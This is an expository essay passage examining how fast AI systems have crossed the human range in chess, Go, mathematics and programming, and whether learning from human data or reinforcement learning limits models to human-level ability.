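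The explanation Alexander finds most complete is that the human range is enormous. He imagines an IQ scale for all animals, much like the one in *What is superintelligence?*, with chimpanzees at 20 and Einstein at 200. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee would need another 45 years at the same pace to reach Einstein. This matches the slow crossings, but only because Alexander chose the numbers to match them. He tries to check them against brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The ratio between chimpanzees and mice is larger than the ratio between people and chimpanzees (5 against 3), but the difference is smaller (2 against 5). The comparison is inconclusive without a reason to prefer ratios or differences. Brain size is also a poor guide to differences among people.

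Barnett's distinction between competence and the ability to learn resolves much of the conflict more simply. Yudkowsky was comparing brains, while AI Impacts' chess and Go studies compare skill levels that people reach through years of study. The distinction does not explain everything, because programs also took 22 years to get from the level of the average tournament player to that of the champion, and both players had studied the game.

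### Faster computers and chosen tasks

Part of each crossing time was spent waiting for better hardware. Early chess programs examined moves and replies as far ahead as they could. If every position offers 30 moves, looking one move further multiplies the work by 30, or by about 5.5 with the best possible use of a standard shortcut. When computing speed doubles every two years, it takes about five years to grow 5.5-fold. Exponential growth in speed thus produced only a steady rise in playing strength.

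Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, estimates that each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 Elo points. A doubling every two years for 49 years would account for roughly 740 to 1,470 of the 2,100 points between the 1957 program and Rybka. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested later versions of Stockfish and attributes 30 to 50 per cent of progress to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. If developers could increase their computing power much faster than this, their programs would go from beginner to champion sooner, at least for the part of the progress that depends on computing power. Human effort also varied, and Go programs improved quickly once DeepMind started working on the game.

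Grace thinks that slow crossings of the human range in separate skills suggest a slow crossing for general AI, since a combination of many gradual improvements would also be gradual. But she thinks general AI might cross much faster if it used methods that benefited as much from extra hardware as human brains seem to benefit from extra size. From the correlation between brain size and intelligence, she very roughly estimates that doubling a human brain would add 300 Elo points, five to ten times the effect of doubling a chess program's hardware. This estimate assumes that larger brains cause higher intelligence, which the comparison between men and women makes doubtful.

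The choice of tasks also affects how long a typical crossing appears to take. AI Impacts' index of its case studies, *Range of human performance*, lists five crossings, four of them in games. Games have fixed rules and clear winners, and programs can practice them easily, so progress is easier than in medicine or scientific research. Arithmetic, where machines passed people almost at once, is missing from the list, and including it would shorten the typical crossing. Unfinished crossings are missing too, which makes the typical crossing look shorter than it is and hides possible ceilings. A task in which programs had stalled at the level of a good amateur would have no finishing date and could not appear in the table.

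## Language models compared with the full spread of human performance

Chess and Go programs each play one game. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing and can attempt almost any task that people can put into words. Researchers can therefore compare one system with people across many abilities. Most of these comparisons are crude because they compare the model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with a single "human" score, which may come from a few graduate students or from paid volunteers on the internet.

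### Difficulty measured by the share of people who succeed

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) rate a question by the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. They begin with questions that many people have already answered, taken from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the public ICAR reasoning tests, UK Biobank and a smaller collection. One PISA question gives a formula relating the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and asks for his walking speed. Only 19 per cent of the 15-year-olds tested got it right.

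A language model then uses written descriptions of each level to rate every question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural science. A question counts towards a demand's scale only if none of its other ratings is higher, so a reasoning question that is hard mainly because of its vocabulary does not distort the reasoning scale.

The next step goes from the people who took the test to everyone else. The researchers give a language model the question, the success rate and a description of the test takers. They ask what percentage of people worldwide would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and illness. If *p* is the estimated share, the question's level is

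L = −log_B(*p*)

where *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3.

The same written level was rarer among people for some abilities than for others, so the researchers estimated a separate base for each ability. The base was about 5.1 for knowledge and about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes a competent person. At level 5, about one person in 3,500 would succeed on a knowledge question (5.1⁵), but only one in 34 million on a volume question (32⁵). A model at level 5 on both would therefore rank far higher against people on volume. Romero and colleagues report that, after this correction, current models rank higher against people in knowledge than in other abilities.

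The weak point is the use of language models to estimate how the whole world would do. The researchers tested this step on samples where the overall result was known. They told a model how one group had done and asked it to predict the result for everyone who took the test. The predictions were wrong by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 on TIMSS. Assuming that everyone did as well as the group would have given average errors of 6.8 points on ICAR and 12.9 on TIMSS. The models' adjustments helped on ICAR, but on TIMSS three of the five models did worse than no adjustment. Predictions based on results from the United States, England and similar countries had a correlation of about 0.59 with the true figures, compared with 0.02 for predictions based on a group of countries that included Singapore, Korea and Finland.

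Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so nobody can check the final estimates. They are also least reliable at the top of the range, because most of the questions come from tests for schoolchildren or short reasoning tests for the public, which contain little that only one person in a million could answer. Because the world's population includes infants and people with dementia, a model can score well above the average person on these scales and still do worse than most healthy adults with some schooling. The method could become a good way to compare a machine's different abilities, but it cannot yet show where the best human performance falls on these scales.

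### Crossing times in mathematics and programming

Contests with new problems every year are better evidence about the top of the range, because a model cannot have seen the answers in training. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students six problems worth 42 points in total. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 points in 2024, a silver-medal score. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

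Five students scored the full 42 in 2025, so the best contestants were still ahead of AI. AI companies have since reported perfect scores on the 2026 problems. However, at least one student gets the maximum score in most years, so a perfect score cannot show that an AI is better than the best contestant.

Programming contests show how much of the human range can lie above a high percentile. In early 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode finished around the middle of the field in contests on Codeforces, a website that gives users Elo-style ratings. In December 2024, OpenAI reported a rating of 2727 for its model o3, above more than 99 per cent of the site's users. The best human was rated over 1,000 points higher, and under Elo's formula a player with a 1,000-point lead is expected to take 99.7 per cent of the points. Nine months later, about three and a half years after AlphaCode's result, an OpenAI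 system solved all 12 problems from the world finals for university teams, while the best human team solved 11.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists scored 65 per cent and the best model 39 per cent in late 2023. Margondai and colleagues report that models passed the specialists within roughly a year, and that machines have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one to two years. Expert level here means the average for people in the field, which is some way below the best human's performance.

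FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with known answers. It comes from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48, or 13 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

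The corrections explain part of the rise, since Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But even if 42 per cent of Tier 4 was faulty and GPT-5 Pro had the right answer to every faulty problem, its score would still have been only about 55 per cent. Another reason for caution is that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, could see 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, though Epoch withheld the other 20.

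An earlier Epoch analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, pooled the runs of many models from about the time of GPT-5. It estimated that these models would solve fewer than 70 per cent of the problems even with many more attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This was a sensible estimate of the ceiling for those models, but it gave no reason to expect the same ceiling for their successors.

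Epoch writes in *FrontierMath* that school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and that by the end of 2025 systems were solving problems meant only for top experts. Chess and Go programs took decades to cross the human range. The comparison somewhat favors language models, because the chess and Go figures start with beginners, while most of the language model figures start at a higher skill level. AI companies also increased their spending on computing much faster than ordinary chess computers improved.

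### Problems that nobody had solved

Some person can already solve any question with a known answer, so problems that no human has solved are a more direct test of conclusion B, that machines can exceed the level of the best people. But mathematicians solve open problems all the time, so a machine that solves one has shown only that it can do the work of a research mathematician. To show that it is better than the best mathematicians, it has to solve problems that they have seriously tried and failed to solve, or solve far more open problems than any of them could.

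Many open problems have attracted little effort. Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 entries changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of the solutions turned out to be years old. Epoch AI therefore asked Bloom to pick the hardest and most interesting problems that were still open in August 2026. He chose 68, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it.

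Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the first results. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had no internet access, only a stored library of mathematics papers and software tools. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, one for $218 and the other for $247, while four other models solved none.

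Epoch then reran Astra with larger budgets and different set-ups, at a total cost of more than $220,000, and it solved three more problems. Each of those solutions cost over $300, so the official score partly reflects the budget. More attempts at similar prices would probably not have solved many more problems. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but it failed in all 172 attempts at the problems it never solved.

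The requirement to use Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary research. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long. Others later wrote a Lean version, which took 1.2 million lines because they had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might find a proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

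The unit-distance result is strong evidence for B because people had tried hard to settle the conjecture. It was about 80 years old, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a smaller problem with a clearer record of failed human attempts. Will Brian and Paul Larson published that conjecture in 2019 after failing to settle it, and they failed again in several later attempts. Brian had rated it as only moderately interesting before an AI solved it.

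### OpenAI's manuscripts and what others have checked

After the unit-distance proof, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results on long-standing problems. Willison (2026), a software developer, notes that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs may still be correct, but the model was less far ahead of the people working on those problems than it first appeared.

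In September the company announced a much bigger result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such flows can break down, with a version in Lean. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 copies of the system, working together, found the proof in 88 hours, and that another model took 17 hours to put it into Lean. At that point neither the institute nor any independent group had confirmed the proof, although Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium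 Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved.

OpenAI began this work after hearing rumours that two researchers had settled a related problem. The researchers' result was about different equations, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had solved that problem first. Such a rumour can help by suggesting that the time is right to try, but it does not supply a proof.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and a claimed resolution of a 1940s problem about operator algebras. A panel of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI said the release contains solutions to hundreds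 of open questions, but the panel had not endorsed them.

The first correction came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22 per cent, as checked in Lean. The two percentages are probably compatible, because many manuscripts are companions to a main result and 162 is about 44 per cent of the 372 main results.

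A proof checked in Lean is very unlikely to contain a logical error, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the famous problem and that the result is new and important. The manuscripts without a Lean version need full review, which could take specialists years.

OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. If each family answers one of them, the model produced a publishable result for about one problem in eleven. Astra's much lower rate of 2 in 68 is not comparable, because Bloom picked his problems for difficulty and OpenAI chose its own. The October model also did well on Bloom's list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, and that OpenAI's release accounted for many of them.

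Even if a fair number of the manuscripts fail, the rest would exceed what any mathematician has produced in so short a time. Erdős, who was famous for his output, published about 1,500 papers in his lifetime. This comparison supports B on speed and quantity. The best evidence on the quality of single ideas is a solution to a problem that strong mathematicians had failed to solve, such as the unit-distance disproof. The Navier–Stokes proof would be stronger evidence if it is correct, though 10,000 copies working together are closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to one deeper mind.

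### Where people are still ahead

Today's models are weakest at some things nearly everyone can do. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at 12 per cent of real household tasks. Most adults would do far better, so machines fall below the human range at housework, though they are near its top or beyond it in parts of mathematics.

People also learn from much less data than language models do. A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, and language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Needing so much data matters little in mathematics or programming, where text is plentiful and a computer can check many of the answers, but it could matter a great deal in work that leaves few records, such as running a particular factory.

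People used to do clearly better than AI systems on long projects. In one comparison on AI research tasks, which tested systems from 2024 or earlier, the best systems scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. Later systems can work for much longer, so the time limit at which people start to outscore them has probably increased.

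In mathematical research, people still chose the questions that models answered. OpenAI's staff selected the 4,000 problems, decided which results were worth publishing and edited at least one of the papers to make it readable. Mathematicians have complained that some AI proofs are hard to learn from. None of this proves that a model would choose questions or explain proofs worse than a good mathematician, because nobody has reported a fair comparison on either task.

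No single model leads in every field, either. Epoch AI's *AI in math* combines many benchmarks into an index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 for mathematics. In software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. A superintelligence would have to combine these strengths in one system.

These human leads have tended to shrink. On GAIA, a set of practical questions that are easy for people, human respondents scored 92 per cent in 2023 and GPT-4 scored 15 per cent. Margondai and colleagues note that systems built on later models have scored substantially higher. People have kept their lead for longer in household work and learning from little data, but there is no sign of a ceiling in either, since machines are still well below the best people and still improving.

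### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has a popular measure of AI progress called the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to finish a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

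METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A long horizon does not mean that a model is better than people, because every task in the set is one that a skilled person has finished or could finish. The human time measures only how big the task is. A model with a horizon of 16 hours fails half of the 16-hour tasks, which a competent professional would usually complete. The calculation does not include the model's own working time, which might be ten minutes or three days.

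The time horizon also depends heavily on the choice of a 50 per cent success rate. Margondai and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a constant chance of failure per minute of a task. On that assumption, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours (16 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Margondai and colleagues give a somewhat larger gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, a factor of about four.

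METR's time horizon is good evidence of how quickly machines are taking over longer pieces of ordinary professional work. Like a school exam, it is less useful for judging whether AI ability has a ceiling, because a model could complete every task and still be no better than the people whose times METR used to measure the tasks' length.

### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that recent years had proved Yudkowsky's picture of a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". This puzzled some readers, who had taken the 2008 diagram to be about the room above Einstein. He then confirmed that he meant he had been wrong about how long machines would take to get from apparently matching the village idiot to apparently matching Einstein. He had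 not changed his mind about how much room there is above Einstein.

He also defended part of his record, pointing out that he had won a bet against peers who disagreed with him on this subject, apparently the one about how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The period in question, he said, was about five years, less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history. He added that machines had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024, so little time had passed since then.

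Critics thought this was too generous to Yudkowsky. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had said that by a "fast" rise to far beyond human intelligence he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. People who knew his work at the time remembered him expecting the same. Even two or three years is slow compared with those forecasts. His defenders answered that the forecasts were about machines that improve themselves, which language models could not yet be said to do without people. That is a fair reading of the forecasts, but it means the speed of language models' progress neither confirms nor refutes them.

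Another dispute was over whether language models are evidence of how far apart human minds are. Some blamed the models' slow climb on training with human writing, which may make ordinary performance much easier to copy than outstanding performance. Others suggested that the models make up for mediocre reasoning with enormous knowledge. If so, a machine might move slowly through the human range by learning more facts and methods, even if only a small change in design separates an average brain from a great one. Romero and colleagues' finding that models are furthest ahead in knowledge fits this idea. The mathematics of 2026 fits it less well. Knowledge of earlier work clearly helped with some of the proofs, but a model could not have remembered a disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, because nobody had written one.

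Those proofs also make the concession seem slightly premature for mathematics. If Epoch is right that school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, systems progressed from that level to the unit-distance disproof in about two years. That is much longer than the weeks or hours discussed in 2008, and people did most of the work of improving the systems. But it is less than a tenth of the time chess programs needed to get from beginner to champion.

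## Whether learning from human work holds a system at human level

Language models learn mostly from human writing, which might cause their ability to stop near human level. Training a system to reproduce what people wrote or did is called imitation learning. The argument is that such a system can be no better than the people it copies, so imitation learning would have a method ceiling at their level of ability.

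*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the claim that learning from human work holds a system at human level. Suppose the questions in a training set are randomly assigned to several experts, and a system learns to give each answer exactly as often as the experts do. Its average score will equal the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best expert. But the proof only covers a system that copies mistakes as faithfully as correct answers. A system that always gives the experts' most common answer can beat the best expert.

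### How copying can remove mistakes

Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 21.6 per cent of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

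The gain disappears if the judges all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty textbook, and a majority of any size is then right only 60 per cent of the time. More often, people share some of their errors. Suppose a common misconception leads everyone to the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, and each judge is right 75 per cent of the time on the rest. Each judge still scores 60 per cent overall, but a majority vote can't score more than 80 per cent, however many judges take part.

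Copying can also combine the knowledge of people who are good at different things. Suppose a historian, a chemist and a lawyer take a multiple-choice exam that covers their three subjects equally, with four options per question. Each is always right in their own subject and guesses in the other two, so each scores 50 per cent. On a typical question, the correct option gets half of the answers and each wrong option gets a sixth. A system that reproduces these proportions also scores 50 per cent, while one that always gives the most common answer scores 100. The second system would beat all three experts using only answers that they gave.

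### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by training small language models on chess games that people played on Lichess in 2023. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. These ratings use Glicko-2, a system related to Elo. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

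Each model then played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most probable move. At temperature 1, it picks moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move, which works like a majority vote among the players it learned from.

At a temperature near zero, the first two models reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 therefore outrated the best of them by at least 450 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 93 per cent under Elo's formula. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions. We would expect this pattern if weak players mostly play sensibly and lose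 through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

The third model did not surpass the players it learned from. Those players varied less in the moves they chose, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the effect needs varied data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

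The experiment disproves the claim that a copying system can never beat the people it copies. It is much weaker evidence that copying can take a system past the best people, because all three models were still far below strong human players, and the effect had already vanished at 1500. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

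### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's Go programs allow a comparison between learning with and without human examples. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. It then improved by playing against versions of itself, using reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of copying examples. AlphaGo Zero, the stronger version from October 2017, started from random moves and learned only by playing itself.

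Starting from human games did not hold AlphaGo at the human level. In 2016, it won its second game against Lee Sedol, in which it played Move 37 on the fifth line of the board. Players learn to make this kind of move on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake.

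Human examples were also unnecessary. DeepMind trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games alone. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within a day. According to Silver, over 40 days of training AlphaGo Zero discovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for new ones. Top players now study the new sequences.

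*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) argues that a language model's design fixes the set of functions it can represent, and that training only moves the model around within that set. On this view, a model is like a pocket calculator, and only engineers can expand what it can represent. This may be true, but it doesn't show where the limit lies. AlphaGo Zero also had a fixed design, and it played far better than the best humans. Thomas could reply that Go skill is competence and that intelligence means creating new explanations, but then his argument sets no limit on how well a machine can perform a task.

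### Rewards for correct answers

AI companies now apply reinforcement learning to language models too. They begin with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and give it problems whose answers a program can check. The model typically makes eight or more attempts at each problem. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

In a common version of reinforcement learning, an attempt's weight in training is its reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This makes it hard to learn anything the base model can't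 already do occasionally. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal result that such methods make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training adds new ability or only brings out what the base model could already do. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is

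1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it within 256 attempts. When the number of attempts, *k*, is large, the measure shows which problems a model can solve at all.

In one experiment by Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised a small model's success rate per attempt on hard mathematics problems from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent. But the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest, a base model solved 23, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures, and concluded that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the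 range of problems it could solve, but this only passes on an ability the stronger model already has.

Yue and colleagues point out that language models differ from AlphaGo Zero because there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a language model can't rely on random output to earn its first rewards. It needs the patterns learned by the base model to produce anything sensible, but those patterns also keep it from trying unusual approaches.

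### The dispute over lucky guesses

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k counts correct answers reached through bad reasoning. Answers in the contest just mentioned are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time.

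Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also argue that rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards good reasoning. For example, if sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and unsound reasoning 20 per cent, sound reasoning earns more reward on average, so training makes it more common.

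Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the base model's rarest successes. The model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. The base models also caught up in programming, where a program has to pass a series of tests, which is nearly impossible by guessing. However, Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on newer programming problems.

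Yue and colleagues conclude that a trained model can't solve problems outside its base model's reach. Even if they are entirely right, that limit need not be at human level, because the base model combines the writing of millions of people and may be able to solve more problems than any one of them. If the base model produces a useful idea once in ten thousand attempts, a company with a reliable checker can find it and train the model to produce it often.

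### Experiments in 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why the range of problems a model can solve can shrink even while it learns to solve new ones. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the model is already almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can hardly improve the 256-attempt score, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model may lose the ability to solve other problems.

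Their records fit this explanation. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. On two sets of hard problems, the last three quarters of training raised success per attempt only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then tried a method that concentrates on problems where every attempt failed. It penalizes those attempts, which makes other approaches more likely. On a 2025 contest with 30 problems, the trained model solved 19 within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model. On three other tests, its score stayed within half a percentage point of the base model's. This is modest evidence of new ability, because a gain of three problems is small and a base model that could solve a problem once in a thousand attempts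 would usually fail 256 times in a row.

In one controlled experiment, reinforcement learning produced no new methods of reasoning. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, made up a form of arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stood for numbers, so that a small model couldn't rely on mathematics it had already learned. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers taught the model to work forwards, backwards or both ways, and then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. Models taught only one way levelled off at about 50 or 60 per cent correct, while models taught both ways learned which to use for each problem and got at least 95 per cent right.

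If this holds generally, the ceiling depends on the methods in the training data. Models might then be unable to invent a new kind of proof but could still choose among known methods and apply them better than people do. *OMEGA* (2025) also suggests this limit, since reinforcement learning helped with familiar kinds of mathematics problem but left accuracy near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

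A model that combines known steps can still solve longer problems than those it trained on. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped models solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and with arrangements of operations they had not seen. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems improved results on chains of three. One model scored 73.7 per cent on the chains, compared with 46.4 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning.

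Such gains blur the line between adding ability and bringing it out. A model that gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate per step to 95 per cent, it will complete the proof 36 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that practice on simple steps can produce long chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Most human proofs also combine steps that mathematicians could already do, which weakens the objection that the model gained no new ability because it could already do each step.

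Later evidence is still divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes a model's answers without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reports an experiment in which the range of problems models could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and levelled off on others. According to the survey, how severe the limit is depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

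Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs, so they don't rule out that models could find new methods after much longer training. AlphaGo Zero, for example, first rediscovered human patterns of play and only later replaced them. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture is better evidence about the largest systems, although the proof alone doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

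### Why progress often slows after human level

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, has observed that progress on a task often slows once a system passes people. One reason he gives is that people are already close to the lowest possible error on some tasks, such as recognizing objects in photographs. This ceiling comes from the task, so changing the training method would not remove it.

His other reasons concern the loss of human help. While a system is worse than people, its developers can pay people to label more examples. Once it makes fewer mistakes than the labellers, their labels may add more errors than they correct. Developers also lose a useful form of error analysis, asking what a person noticed in the cases that the person got right and the system got wrong.

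Developers can also use people's results to judge how much improvement is possible. If a speech system gets 10 per cent of words wrong and a careful listener gets 4 per cent wrong, at least six percentage points of the error are avoidable. Once the system reaches 3 per cent, its developers no longer know whether the remaining error is avoidable, so they find it harder to decide what to work on next.

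If Ng's explanation is right, progress should slow after human level, but it need not stop. Developers can still get better labels from a panel of experts than from any one expert, and some tasks don't need human labels. In chess, for example, the rules determine who won, and the top programs improved only somewhat more slowly after passing the best human.

### Work without a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning of this kind works best where a program can check the result. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes it as limited to verifiable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. The paper proposes learning from demonstrations instead, which brings back the dependence on examples. Practice on checkable problems also may not help much elsewhere. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that reasoning learned this way helps much less with general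 question answering than with tasks that have verifiable answers.

Much valuable work cannot be checked quickly. A doctor may not know for years whether a treatment for a chronic illness was the best choice. Nobody can compare the result of a legal strategy with the result a different strategy would have produced in the same case. In history and philosophy, experts may never agree on which of two interpretations is better.

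Developers can ask people to rate a system's work and use the ratings as the reward. The system can then become better at the work than the raters, because judging is often easier than doing. Many people who could never write a good joke can tell when one is funny. But the ratings don't reward merits that the raters can't see. If Go experts had rated AlphaGo's moves one at a time, they might well have trained it not to play Move 37.

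In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argue that progress from human data is slowing and that new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries lie beyond what such data contains. If people judge a system's actions before seeing the consequences, the system can't learn strategies that those people underrate. Silver and Sutton want systems to act over long periods and learn from measured results instead. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching program from exam results. People could still give feedback on results they had experienced, such as whether a cake tasted good.

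Learning from results could raise the limit on a system's ability wherever results eventually arrive, but it may be slow. AlphaGo Zero played about 29 million games against itself in 40 days, whereas a single trial of a treatment can take years. A simulation would help, but only if it were accurate in the situations that people understand poorly.

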